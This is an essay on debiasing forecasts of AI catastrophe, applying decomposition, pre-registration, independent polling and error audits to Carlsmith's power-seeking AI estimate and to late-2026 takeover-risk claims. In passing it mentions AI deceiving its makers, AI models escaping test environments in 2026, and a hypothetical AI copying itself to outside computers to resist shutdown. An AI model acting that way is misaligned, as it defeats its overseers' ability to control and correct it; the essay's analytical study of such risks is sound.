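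The instruction worked because it told people what to do. A campaigner might praise a survey in which 40% of AI engineers feared extinction, although only 15% of those invited had replied. She can ask whether she would have objected to the response rate if the survey had reported 4%. If so, she should object to it here too.

Later experiments found similar benefits in other settings. In 2000 Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer asked German car experts to value a used car after hearing a high or low suggestion from someone else. Their valuations moved towards the suggestion, but much less if they first had to think of reasons it might be wrong. In 1997 Babcock and colleagues returned to their imaginary lawsuit and had some pairs of volunteers list the weaknesses in their own cases before negotiating. Of those pairs, 4% failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others.

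A couple of good objections may be a better check on a claim than a long list. In 2002 Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker asked people to think of either two or ten ways a past war could have ended differently. Those asked for ten ended up more convinced that the real outcome had been inevitable, apparently because they found it so hard to come up with that many.

The easiest way to cheat at considering the opposite is to choose a weak opposing view. A person who expects catastrophe can refute an imagined sceptic who thinks computers are just calculators, and believe the check was thorough. It is safer to get the objection from someone who believes it. The exercise can correct how a person weighs the evidence they already have, but it doesn't reveal studies that nobody looked for, so the selection of evidence stays as one-sided as before.

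### Break the claim into steps

A forecast of catastrophe usually depends on several things happening in turn. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, separated them in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can affordably build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans and understands how power works | 65% | 65% |
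| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

A reader can now dispute a specific step. Someone impressed by recent progress might raise the first figure to 95%, but the total would rise only to 7.5%. Most of the doubt is about the third and fifth steps, which math test scores don't settle.

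Carlsmith was unusually open about how uncertain his numbers were. His lowest and highest plausible figures gave totals of about 1% and about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He also warned that most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues "*heavily* selected for being concerned", and that this probably affected his judgment in ways he couldn't correct. In May 2022, about a year after first publishing the report, he added a note that his overall estimate was now above 10%. The note gives only the new total, so readers can't tell which step he had reconsidered.

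Yudkowsky objects to the method itself. His 2016 post *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* discusses the forecaster Nate Silver, who had listed six things Donald Trump needed to do to win the Republican nomination and given each a 50% chance, for an overall chance of 1.6%. After Trump had done four of the six, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of the nomination, while his chance on prediction markets was 74%.

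Yudkowsky thought Silver had forgotten to update. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes his explanation that someone judging a later stage must imagine a world in which every earlier stage has already happened. A Trump who had won the early contests was a stronger candidate than the one Silver pictured in the summer of 2015. Similarly, if AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's precautions, those precautions must be poor, and the next step becomes more likely.

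People also dislike giving very high probabilities. According to Arbital's article *Multiple stage fallacy*, anyone who refuses to give them can drive the apparent chance of almost anything toward zero by splitting it into enough steps and multiplying their probabilities.

| Chance given to every step | 3 steps | 6 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 26% | 11% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 60% |

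A sceptic who wants a low answer can therefore keep adding steps. A person who wants a high one can do the reverse and list many separate routes to disaster. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how slightly overestimating each of a large number of routes produces an enormous total. If ten routes each have a real chance of 1%, and someone calls each of them 5% because that sounds modest, the sum rises from 10% to 50%. Psychologists have measured a version of this. In 1994 Tversky and Koehler reported that students put the share of deaths from natural causes at 58%, but at 73% in total when they estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately. (Both were too low, so listing the parts happened to improve that answer.)

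Multiplication is still valid despite Yudkowsky's objection, though the objection is a good reason to be careful with it. Six things that must all happen are less likely together than any one of them alone. Direct forecasts of the final outcome can hide the same steps, so nobody can examine them. Carlsmith tried to guard against the problem with a three-step version, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also comes to about 5%. He admitted that he was by then used to thinking in six steps, so the agreement between the two estimates is weak reassurance. A better test would give three steps to one group of forecasters and six to another. If the second group's final probability were much lower, the difference would measure the bias.

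### Say what would lower the estimate, and by when

An advocate can usually explain afterwards why events fit their theory, but this is harder if they wrote down beforehand what would count against it. In 2015, Kaplan and Irvin looked at large US government-funded trials of heart treatments. Before 2000, when researchers did not have to register their main outcome in advance, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit. After 2000, only 2 of 25 did. Other things changed over the same years, including the treatments, but it is unlikely that the treatments became so much less effective.

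The possible rises and falls in an estimate, weighted by their probabilities, have to balance. Suppose someone puts a danger at 20%, and thinks a certain warning sign has a 90% chance of appearing by next June if the danger is real and a 40% chance if it isn't. The chance of seeing the sign is then 50% (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4). The estimate should rise to 36% if the sign appears and fall to 4% if it doesn't.

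The researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave a good example of a concrete threshold for checking a forecast in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He wrote that he had seen fairly strong arguments for very fast AI progress that year, which might have meant that by August AI could complete software tasks that take people eight hours, with a 50% success rate. Progress was only somewhat faster than before. The length of task that AI could manage had been doubling about every 135 days, compared with about 210 days historically, and there had been no very large jump. Such a threshold is most useful when the forecaster publishes it before the results are in.

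Forecasters can also lower the threshold they expect an AI to have to reach. Kokotajlo and colleagues brought their dates forward in April 2026 partly because Kokotajlo had changed his view of what it would take to automate coding. He had thought an AI would need to complete, four times out of five, tasks that take a person three years. He cut this to one year because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. He may well have been right, and he announced the change openly. But when a model's performance counts as progress toward a threshold and is also the reason for lowering it, the same evidence shortens the forecast twice.

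Some dangers may give no useful sign in time. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone will die because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, and the rest of the title says the answers will come too late. That might be true of whether everyone will die. But if nothing we could observe before the disaster would justify lowering an estimate, nothing would justify raising it either, and whoever made the estimate should stop citing each new incident as confirmation.

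### Ask people separately, and pay for criticism

Ten people who have heard one another's estimates give less information than ten who haven't. In 2011 Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 Swiss students factual questions, such as the length of a border, and let some of them see the others' answers. The students who saw them gave answers that were closer together and became more confident, but as a group they were no more accurate.

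Discussion can still help if people make private estimates first. In 2018, Navajas and colleagues described an experiment in which 5,180 people in Buenos Aires answered general-knowledge questions alone, then in groups of five. The average of just four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of everyone's first answers. So it makes sense to collect private estimates, let people argue, and keep the estimates from before and after. A movement's leaders could do this before a conference for almost nothing.

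These studies used questions with known answers. For outcomes that nobody will observe, Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock proposed "reciprocal scoring" in 2021. Forecasters in one group earn money for predicting the median answer of another skilled group that they can't consult. If they believe the others are trying hard to be right, their best strategy is to try to be right themselves. On questions that did have answers, people paid this way were about as accurate as people paid for accuracy. But the method is easy to spoil. If everybody knows that the fashionable figure is 10%, both groups can say 10% and collect the money without thinking about the danger, and a forecaster who has noticed a real reason for a different figure would earn less by giving it.

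Paying for criticism brings in people who would not otherwise take part. Effective altruists have tried it several times. A 2022 contest for criticism of the movement drew 341 entries. One top prize went to a review of the charity evaluator GiveWell's calculations and another to a review of an influential forecast of when transformative AI would arrive. The same year, the Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that moved its published estimates of AI risk far enough. This was the best of these designs because it tied payment to a change of mind. FTX collapsed two months later, before anyone could win.

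Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest divided its $225,000 in prizes among six essays, most of which argued that the danger was smaller or further off than many in the movement believed. One inferred from low interest rates that investors did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. Another estimated a chance of under 1% that an AI would deceive its makers by default. The judges said they did not endorse every argument and had liked some entries for making a clear case for a conclusion they disagreed with.

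The prizes therefore drew serious criticism and showed that a funder would pay for views it didn't share. There is much less evidence that they changed anyone's estimate. Before the contest, Open Philanthropy said its panellists' estimates of the probability of catastrophe, if advanced AI arrived by 2070, ranged from about 5% to about 50%. Without the same panellists' estimates from after the contest, outsiders can't tell whether the essays changed them, or by how much. A sponsor can also use a contest to look open to criticism while rewarding the critics it finds most agreeable. Good criticism may also turn out to be mistaken. The argument from interest rates, for example, looks much weaker after the AI progress of 2026.

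### Count which way the errors fall

Careless people make mistakes in both directions, so if nearly all of a group's mistakes favour one side, the cause is probably something other than carelessness. Cope and Allison's counts of misreported obesity research show this one-sided pattern.

Suppose an auditor predicts that a report's errors will exaggerate the danger, then finds ten errors, nine of which do. If each error were equally likely to exaggerate or understate the danger, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely patterns. All ten errors exaggerate the danger in one of these patterns, and exactly nine do in ten of them, so the chance of at least nine is 11/1,024, or about 1%. If she had not predicted a direction, and would have found nine understatements just as striking, the chance would double to about 2%.

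This calculation assumes the errors are independent, but often they aren't. If eight of the nine alarming errors come from copying one bad assumption, the auditor has found only three independent errors, two on her chosen side and one on the other. Chance alone would put at least two of three on that side half the time.

Selective searching is a worse problem. A long report might contain ten errors that exaggerate the danger and ten that understate it. A hostile auditor who checks every alarming sentence and skims the rest could find nine of the first kind and one of the second. Her findings would make the report look slanted even though its errors are balanced. An audit can easily miss enough errors for this to happen. In 2008 Schroter and colleagues reported that reviewers for the *BMJ* found only about three of the nine major errors deliberately inserted into a paper. An audit is more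 convincing if the auditor checks a random sample of pages, or if two auditors with opposite views work through the same text.

In *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who calculate the value of preventing extinction often make three mistakes, each of which leads them to overestimate it. They treat a cut in one century's risk as if it cut the risk for all time. They ignore the other dangers that would remain. And they assume that future populations will be close to the largest possible size, though birth rates are falling in much of the world.

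A simple model shows how much the first two matter. Let x be the chance of extinction in every century and v the value of a century in which humanity survives. The expected value of the future is

v(1 − x) / x

At a risk of 20% a century, the expected value of humanity's future is only 4v, where v is the value of one century. Suppose a programme cuts this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. The gain is only a tenth of v, because humanity still faces a 20% risk in every later century. Someone who multiplied the same two points by a million future centuries would get 20,000v instead.

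In reply, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell and others point out that the risk may not stay constant. Perhaps humanity is living through a "time of perils", an unusually dangerous period, and will be much safer if it gets through. Suppose there is a 10% chance that, after this century, the risk drops to 0.1% per century. If it did, surviving this century would be worth 1,000 centuries, and the same programme would gain 20 of them. Even with only a 10% chance of that gain, the programme's expected value rises from 0.1 v to about 2.1 v, some 20 times as much. Thorstad's result therefore depends on being quite sure that there will be no safe period. But the new estimate depends heavily on the 10% figure, which the formula doesn't provide.

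The three mistakes Thorstad identifies concern the size of the loss and how much a remedy achieves (L and r in the decision rule), so they don't show that anyone's probability of extinction is too high. If errors were equally likely to go either way, all three would exaggerate the value of reducing risk one time in eight by chance, and Thorstad was looking for errors of that kind. His paper is valuable for identifying the errors, but it is weak evidence about the motives of the people who made them.

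Other critics have complained of the opposite bias. A commenter on an earlier version of Carlsmith's report, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, wrote that effective altruists had "a track record of low-balling probabilities" about AI in public. The commenter's evidence included a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy that gave the chance of transformative AI within 20 years as "at least 10%", with no upper bound. A reader who remembers only the 10% will mistake a minimum for a best guess. Like Thorstad, the commenter hand-picked the examples.

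### One in five within a year

Checking a claim about catastrophe for distortion can start with finding out who said what. In November 2026 Buck Shlegeris estimated a chance of perhaps 20% that misaligned AI would end normal life within a year. Wennerberg quoted the sentence on 11 November from a long post Shlegeris had written in response to a forecast published the day before by Lifland and colleagues. Five days later Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, attributed nearly the same sentence to a lecture by Paul Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board. But according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Christiano's own figure was half as high. Wilkins most likely attributed Shlegeris's words to Christiano by mistake. Someone who read both Wennerberg and Wilkins could easily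 have thought that two experts had separately arrived at 20%.

The wording includes wars and the release of biological weapons as well as death and enslavement, so the chance of extinction within the year must be lower than 20%, perhaps much lower. The chance of a milder accident should be higher than 20%. Superforecasters surveyed in 2026 gave a 70% chance that AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, which is about 5% a year if spread evenly over 24 years. Shlegeris gave four times that chance to something far worse. He could fairly reply that the danger is not spread evenly and that the coming year is exceptional, but then most of his estimate depends on how exceptional the year is.

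To consider the opposite, suppose METR had reported in November that AI was not speeding up research at Anthropic. People who raised their estimates because of the real report should have lowered them by a similar amount. If they would instead have said that one evaluator's rough figure for one company proves little, they gave the real report too much weight. Mowshowitz, who is also very worried, made the related complaint that many people were reacting to news they should have absorbed months before, and that some were now going too far. He called losing control in 2027, or serious disruption to ordinary life, realistic but unlikely, which could equally mean 20% or 5%.

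Breaking the estimate into steps is the most revealing check. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano estimates a one-in-three chance, without a slowdown, of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. If normal life ends only by that route, a 20% total requires a 60% chance that such a superintelligence, if it exists, would end normal life.

| Chance that such AI arrives within the year | Chance needed that it then ends normal life before the year is out |
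|---|---|
| 50% | 40% |
| One in three | 60% |
| 25% | 80% |

The figures in the second column are high because the deadline applies to both steps. An AI that arrived halfway through the year would have six months left to turn on people and succeed. Christiano's 10% requires only 30% in that column. Shlegeris may have put more weight on other routes, such as a war between countries racing to build AI first. If those accounted for five of his 20 percentage points, the figure in the middle row would fall from 60% to 45%. He could still be right, but he would need a separate argument, because accepting everything in the November forecast about the speed of progress gives a reader no reason to accept 45%.

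The first step is also uncertain. Jurkovic (2026) thinks a pause is urgent, yet in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* suggests a median of perhaps early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody slows down. That implies a less than even chance that superintelligence arrives by November 2027, and any real chance of a slowdown lowers that probability further.

Shlegeris was more specific about dates than most people. He named an event that everybody would notice and a year in which to look for it. He could also say in advance how his 20% estimate should change if nothing happens in the first six months. If the danger is the same every month, the chance for the remaining six should fall to about 11%. If he thinks most of the danger comes late in the year, it should stay close to 20%. Unless he says beforehand which he expects, he could keep the higher figure until the last week and blame the timing.

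That November, worried researchers seemed to agree, but their agreement was weaker evidence than it appeared because their sources overlapped. Shlegeris was responding to Lifland and colleagues, who relied heavily on METR. Jurkovic also relied on METR, partly through a calculation by Greenblatt, who has worked with Shlegeris at the research group Redwood. A dozen frightening posts could come from one report and a few people's interpretations of it. To avoid this, each researcher would have needed to write down an estimate before reading anyone else's.

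Shlegeris alone has too few settled predictions for a count of errors. The wider record on capabilities is mixed. AI 2027 predicted faster progress for 2025 than occurred, and the same team's forecasts from late that year were too slow. These errors don't look like a steady slant towards alarm. But almost none of the predictions concerned AI systems seizing power, so they don't show whether the same people exaggerate that risk.

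### A "science fictional storyline"

Wennerberg reports that the technology critic Paris Marx has called AI apocalypse scenarios a "science fictional storyline" that makes companies' products sound more capable and their ordinary harms less important. Many people find this argument persuasive, so it deserves the same check for distortion.

Marx gives no probability, which makes the dismissal harder to check than Shlegeris's warning. The chance Marx has in mind could be one in 20 or one in a billion, which have quite different consequences. Asking about a milder outcome helps test the dismissal. When AI models escaped from their test environments in 2026, they did something that would also have sounded like science fiction a few years earlier. A sceptic can accept that this happened and still think extinction absurd, but should then be able to say what would stop events from going further.

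If someone leaked a memo in which an AI company's leaders privately laughed at talk of extinction, critics would rightly treat it as strong evidence for Marx's view that such talk is marketing. They should therefore count it against that view when employees with shares to lose say, in private or on resigning, that they are afraid. Neither the memo nor the employees' fear can support the view if critics would count both as proof of it.

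Splitting a claim into steps shows how much a sceptic must doubt each one. Rejecting even the $1 billion programme implies that the chance of catastrophe is about one in a million. To reach that with Carlsmith's six steps, the steps would need to average 10% each. The first step, that people will be able to build very capable AI, can hardly be that unlikely now. If it is 90%, the other five must average about 6%, including the one about whether companies have strong incentives to build it. That seems far too low when companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the attempt. A sceptic could instead put nearly all the doubt into one step, for example by showing that no AI could ever hold power against human resistance. That would be a much stronger argument than a comparison with films.

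Marx could also name evidence that would overturn the dismissal, such as an AI system that copied itself to outside computers and kept running for a month while its makers tried to shut it down. If Marx would accept only the end of the world as evidence, nothing could overturn the dismissal in time.

Much of the sceptical case about marketing isn't independent, because columnists repeat it from one another, so 20 columns may contain one idea. The record of errors also counts somewhat against sceptics. Superforecasters did worse than experts on all four of the tournament's settled AI questions. That would happen by chance one time in 16 if the questions were unrelated, but they were related, which makes a chance result more likely. The result is also of little use for judging Marx, who has offered no figures that anyone could score.
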